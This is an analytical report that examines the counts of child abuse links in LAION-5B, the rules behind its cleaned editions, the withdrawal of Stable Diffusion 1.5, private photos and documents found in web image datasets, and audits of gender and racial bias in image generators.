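The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION gives the total as 2,236 and does not explain the difference of 625. Some entries probably matched both the Canadian and the Stanford lists, so they count twice in the sum, though LAION could remove each only once. Such overlap is to be expected because the Canadian Centre had checked Stanford's findings and both had drawn on the same known material.

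If overlap is the whole explanation, the Canadian and British lists added 522 links to the 1,714 that Stanford's hashes matched, for a total of 2,236. Those two lists together matched between 1,129 and 1,147 links, depending on how many they shared. That would leave about 1,100 links, nearly half of the total, that only Stanford's hashes matched.

### Whether 2,236 is an upper bound

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM known to its two partners in July 2024. It argues that the number of accessible images must be lower because many of the links no longer worked. It also says the result refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links.

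The argument shows that at most 2,236 of the matched links still led to illegal images in 2024. It does not set an upper limit on the number of abuse images in LAION-5B.

Hash matching cannot find images that no organisation has listed. New abuse images appear all the time, and analysts have not seen all of the old ones. With only the 16 million hashes from its two partners, LAION would have found about 1,140 links and could have called that number an upper bound by the same reasoning. Adding Stanford's 3,114 hashes nearly doubled the count. Some of the extra links may have been suspected entries that were actually legal, but LAION did not find out which.

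Exact matching also misses altered copies of listed images. Carlini and colleagues measured how many image files had changed in a dataset that Google published in 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those, or 38%, still had the same hash. The rest had changed, for instance because a website had recompressed them. This percentage does not apply to LAION's comparison, which involved copies from different places and a shorter time. But exact matching would still fail whenever a hotline's copy of an image differed at all from the copy that LAION had linked to.

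LAION's comparison may have missed images that Stanford had already reported as suspicious. Stanford's hashes presumably came from the entries that Thiel had found in LAION-5B, since there were almost as many hashes (3,114) as suspected entries (3,226). Nearly all of them should therefore have matched, yet at least 1,400 did not. The files may have changed between early 2023, when LAION calculated its hashes, and the autumn, when Stanford examined them, or LAION may have had no hash for some of the entries.

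LAION's estimate of dead links is also weak. LAION subtracts the 1,008 confirmed entries, which were online in December 2023, from 2,236 and concludes that the other 1,228 were very likely dead, because Stanford had used the same Canadian information. But Stanford had examined only part of the dataset. A link could have worked even if Thiel never checked it or the Canadian Centre never confirmed what it showed.

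A link that is dead today may have worked in 2022, when developers downloaded the images to train Stable Diffusion. Dead links therefore matter as much as working ones when assessing an old copy of the dataset or an old model.

Two to five times the number of confirmed entries is about 2,000 to 5,000, and LAION's count is within that range, so the estimates disagree less than they seem to. A few thousand seems a fair guess for the original dataset, though the true number could be further above that than below it. An organisation permitted to handle such images could refine this estimate by running perceptual matching on a complete copy from 2022, if one still exists.

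### The rules for the two cleaned editions

Publishing a corrected list could draw attention to the links that were removed. Thiel had first hoped to clean the dataset but became doubtful for this reason. LAION responded by removing the matched links along with many millions of others, nearly all of them legal. It also removed links to photographs of children that Human Rights Watch had reported on privacy grounds.

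The two editions of Re-LAION-5B follow different rules:

| | Research | Research-safe |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matches | removed | removed |
| Rule based on p_unsafe | removes pairs above 0.95 if the text also contains suspicious keywords | removes all pairs above 0.45 |
| Share removed, according to LAION | 1.121% (65 million) | 3.044% (176 million) |

The keywords came from child-protection organisations. LAION chose a cutoff of 0.95 because, by its account, no match scored lower. However, its review log records 92 samples from Thiel with scores below 0.95. The research edition's rule would not catch those, so their removal depended on the hashes.

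The research-safe rule offers more protection against unlisted images because it removes everything that the software classifies as explicit, whether or not anyone has identified the picture. But it also removes many harmless photographs of women, because p_unsafe wrongly flags them more often than photographs of men.

The published totals do not fit these percentages. Removing 65 million pairs from the 5.85 billion that Schuhmann and colleagues listed should leave about 5.79 billion, but the research edition has 5.53 billion. LAION's download pages for the two editions show where the entries are missing.

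| Part | Original, billions | Research, billions | Research-safe, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.10 |
| Other languages | 2.26 | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| No clear language | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| Total | 5.85 | 5.53 | 5.35 |

The research edition has about 320 million fewer pairs than the original, and the published rule accounts for only 65 million. The remaining 260 million or so are unexplained, and that is far too many to be a rounding error. The research-safe edition is about 176 million pairs smaller than the research edition, which suggests that LAION removed its 3.044% in addition to the pairs already missing. In total, the research-safe edition lacks about half a billion of the original pairs, or 8.5%.

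The percentages themselves look like estimates. LAION says it removed 22.42 million pairs "from 2B" and 65 million from 5.8 billion. The first is exactly 1.121% of 2 billion and the second is 1.121% of 5.8 billion, so LAION may have measured the rate once and multiplied it by round totals. But a small error in the rate would not explain the gap, because the true rate would have to be 5.5%.

Dead links may explain the loss of 4 or 5% of entries from the newer list. An image that had vanished before early 2023 could not have been hashed then unless LAION had kept a copy, and LAION may have dropped entries it could not check. Girrbach and colleagues could no longer obtain 9.3% of LAION-400M in September 2022, so a loss of this size is plausible. Removing duplicates could also explain it, since Merchant and colleagues cite an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B, more than the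 number of entries lost. LAION mentions neither explanation in its account.

Whether the missing entries had hashes affects the dispute over the upper bound. If they had none, LAION never compared their images with the lists of known images, and the figure of 2,236 excludes any matches among them. The cleaned editions would then also be safer, because they would contain only entries that LAION had been able to check.

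### Old copies

LAION advised laboratories to delete from their old copies any entry missing from the new list. Doing so would remove over 300 million entries, although LAION describes the difference as "a few dozen million". The Stanford report had earlier urged anyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to "delete them or work with intermediaries to clean the material", according to Fortune (2023).

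Nobody can check how many followed this advice, but hosting sites can stop offering old versions. Hugging Face has replaced one old copy with a notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, that directs visitors to the cleaned edition. The legal position of people who still have the images is unclear. Thiel told Hendrix that the relevant laws were written for platforms with safety systems or people who act on purpose, and do not fit a researcher with a thousand illegal files among nearly six billion.

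Other image collections have similar problems. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train software for detecting nudity. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that the Centre knows or suspects to be abuse material or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The collection had been available on an academic file-sharing site since June 2019, and the site removed the images after the Centre sent it a notice.

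The 680 abuse images that the Centre found in NudeNet's dataset are about one in 1,000. In LAION-5B, even if all 2,236 matches were among the 176 million pairs that the research-safe rule removed as explicit, the rate would be one in 79,000. NudeNet's sources may have contained a higher share of abuse images, and the Centre defined such images more broadly. The Centre also had the pictures themselves and used manual review as well as matching software, which probably finds more than exact hashes alone. It did not search for abuse images that it had not seen before, so 680, like 2,236, is a minimum.

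The Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model. Deleting the collection now does not change the classifiers already trained on it. The Centre wants research ethics boards to ask where training data comes from, and governments to pass laws about it.

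So far the technology companies' main promise has been voluntary. In April 2024 ten of them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, committed to principles drawn up by the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) argues that the law should require all companies to follow these principles, including by removing abuse images from data before training a model on it.

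### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Cleaning LAION-5B has no effect on models already trained on it. Thiel's report recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless the models had added safety measures. He told Hendrix that there were probably thousands of such models, many of them adapted to produce explicit images. When LAION released the cleaned dataset in August 2024, he praised the improvement and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Thorn made a similar recommendation to developers and hosting sites in a case study in the Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*.

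Runway, the New York company that had released version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before the cleaned dataset came out. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. In the IEEE Spectrum article, AI safety specialists who had been asking Hugging Face and Runway about the model suggest that their questions led to the removal. The timing is consistent with this, but Runway did not confirm it.

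The model had been downloaded more than 6 million times in the preceding month, and removing one copy did little to limit access. Civitai, another hosting site, kept the model along with hundreds of others derived from it, and said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Within about ten days a volunteer group had put version 1.5 back on Hugging Face, where its page has since shown 2.36 million downloads.

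### From the training data to the output

The Canadian Centre's checks establish that LAION-5B contained links to abuse images. The number of those images used to train any particular model is less certain. IEEE Spectrum states that the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and every other model trained on LAION-5B included such material. This is very likely true of version 1.5, but the claim about every other model is too broad, since developers used different parts of the dataset and filtered them differently.

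The first training stage of Stable Diffusion 1 used up to a fifth of the English part of LAION-5B. LAION's log lists 788 English matches from Stanford's hashes, 459 from the Canadian list and 10 from the British one. Because these may overlap, the total is between 788 and 1,257 entries. A random fifth of the English part would contain roughly 160 to 250 of them, minus any whose links were already dead. Later stages used large or highly rated pictures, and nobody has published how many matched entries were among those.

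For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI excluded pictures with a p_unsafe above 0.1. Nearly all the matches had scores of 0.95 or more, so this filter would have removed them, though a few with lower scores could have remained. Stability AI told 404 Media that it had trained its own models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B and that Runway, not Stability AI, had released version 1.5.

Criminals have used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children, including real children, but this doesn't show that the abuse images in LAION-5B contributed to that ability. An image generator can combine things it has learned separately, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had learned from legal pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. Users have also trained copies of the model further on images they chose.

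Thiel's report acknowledges that the abuse images likely have some influence beyond the model's ability to combine the two concepts, though not necessarily a drastic one. It treats repeated copies of the same image as a greater concern, because repetition could make a model reproduce features of a particular victim. This is plausible, since a network is trained more often to predict a repeated image, but the study did not measure the effect in any model.

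No one could legally or ethically run the direct test, which would be to train one model with the abuse images and another on the same data without them. As a harmless substitute, researchers could remove every picture that shows two ordinary things together, train a model on the rest, and test whether it can still combine them.

If models can produce new abuse images mainly by combining what they learn from explicit pictures and from pictures of children, removing a few thousand illegal images would barely reduce that ability. Developers would have to keep the two kinds of picture out of the same training set. Thiel proposed something close to this when he said that LAION-5B needed more than the removal of individual links. The research-safe edition largely achieves this separation by removing most of the explicit pictures. The abuse images must be removed in either case, because copying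 and using them harms the children in them, whatever a model learns.

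## Private photographs and documents found by search and sampling

No organisation keeps a list of hashes for family snapshots, medical photographs or scanned passports, so people have to find them by searching a web dataset or checking a sample of it. Campaigners, journalists and a patient have searched LAION-5B. A research team checked a random sample of CommonPool, a later and larger dataset that also comes from Common Crawl.

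### Photographs of children in Brazil and Australia

In June 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that links in LAION-5B led to 170 photographs of Brazilian children from at least ten states. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) described another 190 photographs, of children from every Australian state and territory. These include newborn babies in doctors' gloved hands, children dancing in their underwear at home, and girls in swimsuits at a school swimming carnival.

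Some captions and web addresses contained the child's name, and in many cases it was easy to work out who the child was and where and when the picture was taken. One caption gave the full names and ages of two boys, three and four years old, and the name of their preschool in Perth. Human Rights Watch could not find this information anywhere else on the internet. Another photograph shows a two-year-old girl with her newborn sister. Its caption and embedded data gave both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital.

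Families had posted some of the pictures on personal blogs and photo-sharing sites, in some cases a decade before LAION-5B existed. Schools and hired photographers had uploaded others. Many of the pictures did not turn up in online searches, so probably few people had seen them. One came from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted", which keeps it out of YouTube's search results. Some of the Australian captions identify First Nations children by their people, such as Anangu or Warlpiri. Many First Nations peoples restrict the reproduction of photographs of the dead during mourning, but they cannot enforce this on copies in a training set.

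For each report, Human Rights Watch reviewed fewer than 5,850 entries, less than 0.0001% of the dataset. It says the true number of such pictures is probably much higher, which must be right. If the entries had been a random sample, 190 finds would imply at least 190 million photographs of Australian children in the dataset, more than 30 for every child in the country. The researchers must have looked where they expected to find such pictures, so their finds can't be used to estimate how many the dataset contains.

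LAION says that Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links in two batches, of 41 and 358. It says that only some of them led to private information about children and that it could not confirm anything sensitive behind many of the others, but it removed all the matching links from Re-LAION-5B. Human Rights Watch says LAION confirmed that the dataset contained the photographs Human Rights Watch had found. Both accounts can be true, because LAION does not define "private information" and may not count a picture of an unnamed child in a swimsuit, though it is private to her family.

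Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) later confirmed that the new list no longer included the reported photographs. The total of 720 is the number of children, and one photograph can show several.

Human Rights Watch also links the photographs to sexual deepfakes of children. The school cases it cites involved at least 85 girls in Brazil and about 50 in Melbourne, and used pictures taken from the girls' social media profiles. These cases show that people can use image generators to make sexual deepfakes of a child whose photograph is online, whether or not that photograph was in a training set.

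### A patient's photographs

In September 2022 a Californian artist who goes by Lapine uploaded a recent picture of herself to Have I Been Trained, a website that searches LAION-5B for similar images. The search found two before-and-after photographs of her face that her surgeon had taken in 2013. She had signed a form that allowed only her doctor to use them. Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022) used her records to confirm her account.

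The surgeon died in 2018, and Lapine suspects someone took the photographs from his files afterwards. Nobody has established how they reached the web. A researcher quoted by Scientific American said such exposures are common because people misplace data, privacy settings are often lax, and systems leak.

While looking for Lapine's pictures, Ars Technica found thousands of similar patient photographs. It's unclear how many were private, since clinics also publish before-and-after pictures as advertising, sometimes with the patient's permission. Lapine could prove a breach because she had the form, but a stranger usually cannot tell from a picture whether the patient agreed to its publication.

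### Identity documents and résumés in CommonPool

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited CommonPool in three steps to measure how much personal information a web dataset contains. CommonPool has 12.8 billion image-text pairs and is part of DataComp, a project Hong had earlier used to test the CLIP cut-off.

1. In April 2025 the team downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, one in every thousand. About 21% of the links failed.
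2. Software read any text visible in the pictures. A second program, Microsoft's Presidio, flagged names, addresses and identity numbers in that text and in the captions.
3. The researchers inspected flagged pictures and counted only those that really contained personal information, because Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for account numbers.

They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and US social security numbers, but do not give a count for these. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption. Another 142 pairs linked a person's full name to their religion, race or sexual orientation. Many came from news articles, and the people named had probably agreed to contribute to the articles but not to the training of an image model.

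About 102,000 pictures in the sample also had location tags embedded in their files. In a check of 5,000 of these pictures, 28.6% had tags with exact coordinates, which implies about 29 million such pictures in all of CommonPool.

Hong and colleagues counted résumés and cover letters more carefully. A keyword search of the text in the pictures found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Discarding illegible documents, obvious fakes and pictures of other things left 805. The team then searched for each person online and accepted 168 documents as real because a LinkedIn profile or news report with the same name matched them in at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year.

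Most of the 168 contained contact details. Some also gave a date of birth, passport number, disability or criminal record, and a few named other people, such as referees or the applicant's children.

Since the sample was one thousandth of the dataset, the best estimate for the whole is 168,000. For something this rare, the usual margin of error for a random sample simplifies to

margin = z × √k,

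where k is the number found. The square root of 168 is about 13. With the usual z of 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range would be 168 ± 25, or 143,000 to 193,000 in the full dataset. The published range is 136,000 to 200,000, which corresponds to a z of about 2.5. The team used a stricter standard because it made several estimates from the same audit and wanted 95% confidence in all of them together.

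Unlike a hand search, a random sample can put an upper limit on how common something is even when it turns up no examples. If the team had found no résumés, it could have said with 95% confidence that the full dataset contained at most about 3,000 that its method would detect. (The chance of missing something with frequency p in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.)

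The true number of résumés is probably higher than the estimate because the search used mainly English keywords, the software misreads some text, and many real people have no public profile to compare. If all 805 documents were genuine, the estimate would be about 805,000. Both estimates are for images, and the number of people is smaller because 20 of the 168 documents had copies on more than one image-hosting site.

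### Faces that escaped the blurring

CommonPool's developers tried to protect the people pictured in it. They ran a face detector over all the pictures and published the position of every face, and their download software blurs those areas unless the user turns this off. Anyone who wants the faces can use the published positions to crop them from the pictures.

To test CommonPool's face detector, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face-analysis service on 100,000 random pictures. The service found faces in 1,445 pictures where the detector had found none. The team checked these by hand and found that 854 showed real people, 357 showed drawings, and 234 had no face at all. If the full dataset has the same rate of missed real faces, the detector missed them in about 109 million pictures, with a range of 100 to 119 million.

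CommonPool's detector had found at least one face in about 25,000 of the same pictures, so it missed only around 3% of the pictures with faces. In a list of 12.8 billion pictures, that still leaves more unblurred faces than any person could check. Most of these faces are smaller than 400 square pixels and hard to recognise. But the estimate leaves out pictures in which the detector blurred some faces and missed others, as well as faces that both programs missed.

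Blurring also does not remove names from captions. According to CommonPool's developers, models trained on the blurred pictures could still classify people's race and gender far better than chance.

### What applies to LAION-5B

LAION-5B almost certainly contains the same kinds of material as CommonPool. Both lists come from Common Crawl, CommonPool's developers say that the two overlap substantially, and searches of LAION-5B have already found medical photographs and pictures of named children. Schuhmann and colleagues also answered yes to the datasheet question about sensitive content, a category that includes health data and government identification.

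If résumés were equally common in both datasets, LAION-5B, which is 46% of CommonPool's size, would contain 62,000 to 91,000 confirmed résumés. The actual number may differ because LAION kept only pairs that passed its CLIP cut-off, and CommonPool did not apply one. A scanned page with a file name as its caption would probably fail, while one captioned "graphic designer résumé" might pass easily, since CLIP can recognize some printed words. Running the same audit on a random sample of LAION-5B would give an estimate based on direct measurement.

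LAION-5B is clearly worse on faces, because LAION did not blur any. If the rate that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found in their sample holds throughout, the English and multilingual parts together contain about 800 million faces large enough for software to classify. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that LAION's volunteers were working on replacing real faces with generated ones.

### Consent

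LAION did not notify the people in the pictures. Schuhmann and colleagues assume that anything on the open web "was intended to be shared freely", and they argue that websites use robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid, to consent to crawling. They concede that the people shown may never have agreed to have their pictures uploaded.

Robots.txt is weak evidence here even of what website owners want. Many sites began to restrict AI crawlers only in 2023, after LAION had collected its links. LAION's download software, which CommonPool's users also run, does not check robots.txt again when it fetches a picture. Hong and colleagues report that a developer of the software cited practical reasons for this. The software follows instructions attached to individual images.

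Hong and colleagues argue that European data protection law covers even a public photograph if the person in it is identifiable. The law makes an exception for sensitive data that people have clearly made public themselves, but this would not cover a picture leaked from a surgeon's files. A research exemption might help a non-profit such as LAION if it has adequate safeguards. The team was interpreting the law for CommonPool, and no court in the cases described here has confirmed that interpretation for LAION-5B.

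### Asking the website to delete a picture

According to The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets*, LAION acts on requests made through its removal form only if the picture comes with identifying data such as a name, phone number or address. Lapine's photographs had no name attached, so she probably had little chance of getting them removed. Yet Ars Technica points out that face-search services can now find a name from a face alone.

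When a friend of Lapine's asked how to remove her photographs, the LAION engineer Romain Beaumont gave the organisation's usual advice to ask the hosting website. LAION gave Human Rights Watch the same answer about the children's photographs. A good argument for this advice is that if LAION removes a link, the picture stays online for other crawlers to collect, whereas deleting it at the source stops all future downloads from that address.

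But people can only remove a picture if they know it is there. Many of the children's photographs did not appear in online searches, and LAION's search page has since gone offline. People also have to find every copy. Of the 168 confirmed résumés, 134 were on image servers belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare, where the applicants may never have put them. Hong and colleagues traced one social security number to a social media account in its owner's name, but CommonPool's link led to a copy on a different site, so it would still have worked if the owner had deleted the original.

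If people regularly got private documents taken down, links to such documents should fail more often than others. In CommonPool, links whose captions mention credit cards or social security numbers fail only slightly more often than average, and links whose captions mention résumés fail much less often.

When a website deletes a picture, the caption stays in LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues say that content deleted by the host is automatically removed from the dataset, but this is true only of the image. If the Perth preschool photograph had disappeared from its website, the dataset would still have contained the boys' names, ages and preschool, possibly as the only public record of these details.

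Every picture in CommonPool was available when its developers built the list in 2023, but by April 2025 one website with about 50 million of the links had a login page. The site's owner may have wanted to keep strangers out, but anyone who downloaded the pictures earlier still has them. Beaumont suggested that people could circulate a list of addresses they wanted developers to avoid, though developers would be free to ignore it.

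Models already trained on a picture are even harder to correct. Human Rights Watch says that current models cannot forget what they have learned. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, told Ars Technica in 2022 that further training could reduce the influence of particular images, but he did not offer to do this for people like Lapine. Researchers had already made Stable Diffusion produce near-copies of some training images when LAION disputed that models trained on its data could reproduce personal data verbatim.

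## Audits of the images that trained models produce

Auditors can test an image generator for demographic skew without seeing its training data. They run the same prompts many times, label the people in the images, and compare each group's share with a reference such as labour statistics. Audits of Stable Diffusion have mostly found higher shares of men and of light-skinned people than in the reference. Some newer generators are more balanced by gender but still have other skews. These audits detect large skews well but do little to explain their causes.

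### How an audit works

A typical prompt is "a photo of a nurse", which leaves gender and race open. Each run can produce a different person, so auditors usually generate between 50 and a few hundred pictures per prompt. They then label each person's gender and race by appearance, mostly with software, but they cannot check the labels against how the people identify because the people are not real.

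Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, define the result as a gap:

gap = |share of pictures with the trait − reference share|

The auditor also chooses a tolerance for the gap. A generator passes if the gap is within the tolerance even after allowing for the margin of error, and fails if the gap exceeds the tolerance after the same allowance. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

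If 70 of 100 pictures show men and the reference is 50%, the gap is 20 points. The usual 95% margin is 9 points, so the true gap is probably between 11 and 29 points. If the tolerance is 10 points, the generator fails. Rahman and colleagues use a more cautious margin, √(ln(2K/α) / 2N), where N is the number of pictures, K the number of generator settings tested and 1 − α the confidence level. For 100 pictures, one setting and 95% confidence, it is 13.6 points. The true gap could then be as small as 6.4 points, which is within the tolerance, so the audit is inconclusive.

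### Jobs, traits and crime in early Stable Diffusion

In an early audit, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations. To label the faces by gender and race, they took portraits of people who had stated their own, averaged the portraits' CLIP vectors for each category, and gave each generated face the label of the closest average.

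By this method, 99% of the software developers were White, compared with 56% in US statistics, and all of the housekeepers, nurses and flight attendants were women. The method probably exaggerates the racial skew because it allows only three racial labels (White, Black and Asian) and counts a face as White even if it is only slightly closer to the White average than to the other two.

The team also generated 100 faces for each of ten descriptions and judged the faces by eye. "A poor person" and "a thug" produced dark-skinned faces, and "a terrorist" produced brown faces with beards. "A white poor person" still produced mostly darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes. These results are consistent with LAION-400M, where Middle Eastern and Black people appear more often than expected with captions about crime.

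The team compared pictures of everyday objects from prompts that named no region with pictures from prompts that specified North America, Asia or Africa. Pictures from the prompts without a region were closest to the North American ones for 96% of kitchens, 99% of front doors and 100% of backyards. But the comparison had no European option, so European-looking kitchens would probably have counted as North American.

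Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, in *Stable Bias*, covered far more jobs. They generated 210 pictures for each of 146 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL·E 2, about 92,000 in total. They did not want to assign a gender or ethnicity to invented people, so they used an indirect method:

1. They made 2,040 reference pictures from 68 prompts that combined gender and ethnicity words, such as "Black woman" or "Latinx person".
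2. Software grouped these pictures into 24 clusters by visual similarity.
3. They assigned each occupation picture to the closest cluster, and counted how many fell into clusters where "woman" was one of the leading gender words.

The table groups the occupations into fifths by the share of women among US workers.

| Occupations | Women among US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
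|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

The team also used a captioning model to describe the pictures. Among captions with a gendered word, 38.0% mentioned a woman for version 1.4 and 33.5% for version 2. These figures are close to the column averages in the table, 38.6% and 33.6%, which came from a quite different method.

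A general tilt towards men describes the results better than exaggeration of each job's majority. If Stable Diffusion exaggerated each majority, women's share in the bottom row would be above 86.8%, but it is below that for all three generators. Exaggeration does happen in particular jobs, since the nurses and flight attendants in Bianchi and colleagues' images were all female.

Both models also under-represented Black people in the fifth of occupations where their share of the workforce is highest. Black people make up 22.1% of US workers in these occupations, but clusters associated with them held 16.8% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4.5% of those from DALL·E 2.

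Bloomberg's reporters generated more than 5,000 images with Stable Diffusion for a 2023 investigation of how it depicts jobs and crime. According to *Stable Biases*, they generated 300 faces for each of 14 occupations, seven high-paying, such as lawyer and engineer, and seven low-paying, such as janitor and fast-food worker. The remaining images showed people associated with crime. Few of the doctors were women, and darker-skinned people were over-represented among low-paid workers and criminals.

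The reporters compared the pictures with US government data, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*. This comparison can show that the output is more skewed than American society, but not that the model amplified the skew in its training data. The subtitle of *Stable Biases* suggests that it may. The comparison is harder to interpret for crime, because official figures cover people whom the police or courts have dealt with, not everyone who breaks the law.

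*Bias in Generative AI* (Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues, 2024) compared images from Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and Midjourney with labour statistics and Google's image results. All three generators under-represented women and African Americans more than either benchmark did. This makes it less likely that the earlier findings resulted only from using labour statistics as the benchmark.

Versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION data. OpenAI has kept DALL·E 2's training data private, and there is no public confirmation that Midjourney used LAION. *Stable Bias* found the strongest skew towards men in DALL·E 2, so such a skew is not limited to models known to have been trained on LAION.

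### The default person

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, examined whom Stable Diffusion 2.1 depicts when the prompt is only "a front-facing photo of a person". They generated 50 images for each of 136 prompts, which used this phrase either alone or with a gender, continent or country added. They then calculated the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images from the original prompt and those of the images from the more specific prompts.

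The default pictures were most similar to those of people from the United States (0.77) and Australia (0.74), and least similar to those of people from Ethiopia (0.34) and Papua New Guinea (0.31). The researchers also looked at the pictures and found light-skinned faces for the default prompt. The evidence on gender is weaker. Similarity was 0.64 with pictures of men, 0.59 with those of women and 0.41 with those of non-binary people. These scores suggest a lean towards men, but they can't be used to count how many of the 50 people looked male.

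CLIP's own biases may have distorted the measurements. Ghosh and Caliskan reply that Stable Diffusion uses the same CLIP vectors internally, but that describes version 1, and version 2.1 has a different text encoder. Their manual check is a better defence against this objection.

### Sexualised women and unrequested violence

During the tests, Stable Diffusion's safety filter replaced some pictures of women with black squares. Ghosh and Caliskan had not planned to study sexualisation, but the black squares led them to run a separate detector that scores pictures from 0 to 1 for how sexually suggestive they are.

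| Prompt | Average "sexy" score |
|---|---|
| Woman from Venezuela | 0.77 |
| Woman from Colombia | 0.73 |
| Woman from Mexico | 0.62 |
| Woman from India | 0.39 |
| Woman from the USA | 0.32 |
| Woman from Egypt | 0.28 |
| Woman from the UK | 0.16 |
| Woman from Ethiopia | 0.14 |
| Woman from Japan | 0.13 |

Prompts for men averaged 0.04. The measured gap for Latin American women is probably too small, because the safety filter had blacked out 17 of the 150 pictures of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru. The table supports a narrower claim than the paper's title, which refers to women of colour in general, because women from Ethiopia and Japan scored lower than British women, and Egyptian women scored slightly lower than American women.

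An earlier test produced almost the opposite result for Japan. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompts such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body" for 50 countries and generated 100 pictures for each country. More than 75% of the Japanese pictures showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35%. The word "body" is more likely to produce nudity than "front-facing photo", and Stability AI had filtered explicit pictures from version 2.1's training data. An audit that uses one prompt and one model version is therefore a poor basis for ranking countries.

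Schramowski and colleagues also measured how often version 1.4 produces offensive pictures without a clear request for them. They searched Lexica, a public collection of Stable Diffusion pictures, for 26 keywords and phrases related to seven kinds of harmful content. They collected the prompts behind up to 250 matching pictures for each search term, which left 4,703 prompts after they removed duplicates. Software rated only 1.5% of these prompts as toxic.

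The researchers generated ten pictures per prompt, with no safety measures. They counted a picture as inappropriate if it was flagged by Q16, the detector LAION used for offensive pictures, or by NudeNet's classifier for exposed genitalia.

| Category of prompt | Inappropriate pictures |
|---|---|
| Shocking images | 52% |
| Violence | 43% |
| Hate | 40% |
| Self-harm | 40% |
| Sexual content | 35% |
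| Harassment | 34% |
| Illegal activity | 34% |
| All prompts | 39% |

The team estimates the false-alarm rate at roughly 9%. If the detectors missed nothing, the true overall rate would be (0.39 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 33%.

These rates do not apply to ordinary prompts, because every prompt in the set had already produced a picture that resembled one of the keywords and was likely to do so again. Many prompts without bad words still produced inappropriate pictures, so checking prompts for such words is a weak safeguard.

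### Newer generators

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, ran the same prompts through four versions of Stable Diffusion. The prompts covered 20 occupations, each phrased five ways, and each version generated 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 8,000. They labeled the pictures with DeepFace.

| Version | Men | White people | Known to have learned from LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 56.7% | yes |
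| 2.1 | 77.3% | 57.1% | yes |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 60.7% | not established |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 62.0% | not established |

The researchers classed half of the occupations as historically female, such as librarian and hair stylist. In these jobs, men made up 65.5% of SDXL's pictures and 45.2% of version 3 Medium's. The newest version was thus the most balanced by gender overall, but it also drew the most White people and made 98% of pilots male, compared with 80 to 88% in the older versions.

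*GLEaN* (2026) also reports that women appear in less than 20% of SDXL's pictures of occupations. It finds that SDXL associates darker skin with labels such as "felon" and "welfare recipient", much as Bianchi and colleagues found for the first version of Stable Diffusion. *BiasIG* (2026), however, rates SDXL and six other models as fairly balanced by sex and much less so by race. Differences in prompts and scoring probably explain the disagreement. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the only one of the eight models in *BiasIG* whose training data is tied to LAION by the evidence here.

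For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues wrote 3,217 neutral prompts about everyday activities, objects and places, and generated 200 pictures per prompt with each of five models. They kept the 2.3 million pictures that showed people of only one perceived gender. Women appeared mostly in scenes of care and contact with people and were under-represented in activities involving money, while men appeared mostly in technical work and physical labour. The researchers did not trace these patterns to LAION or any other training set.

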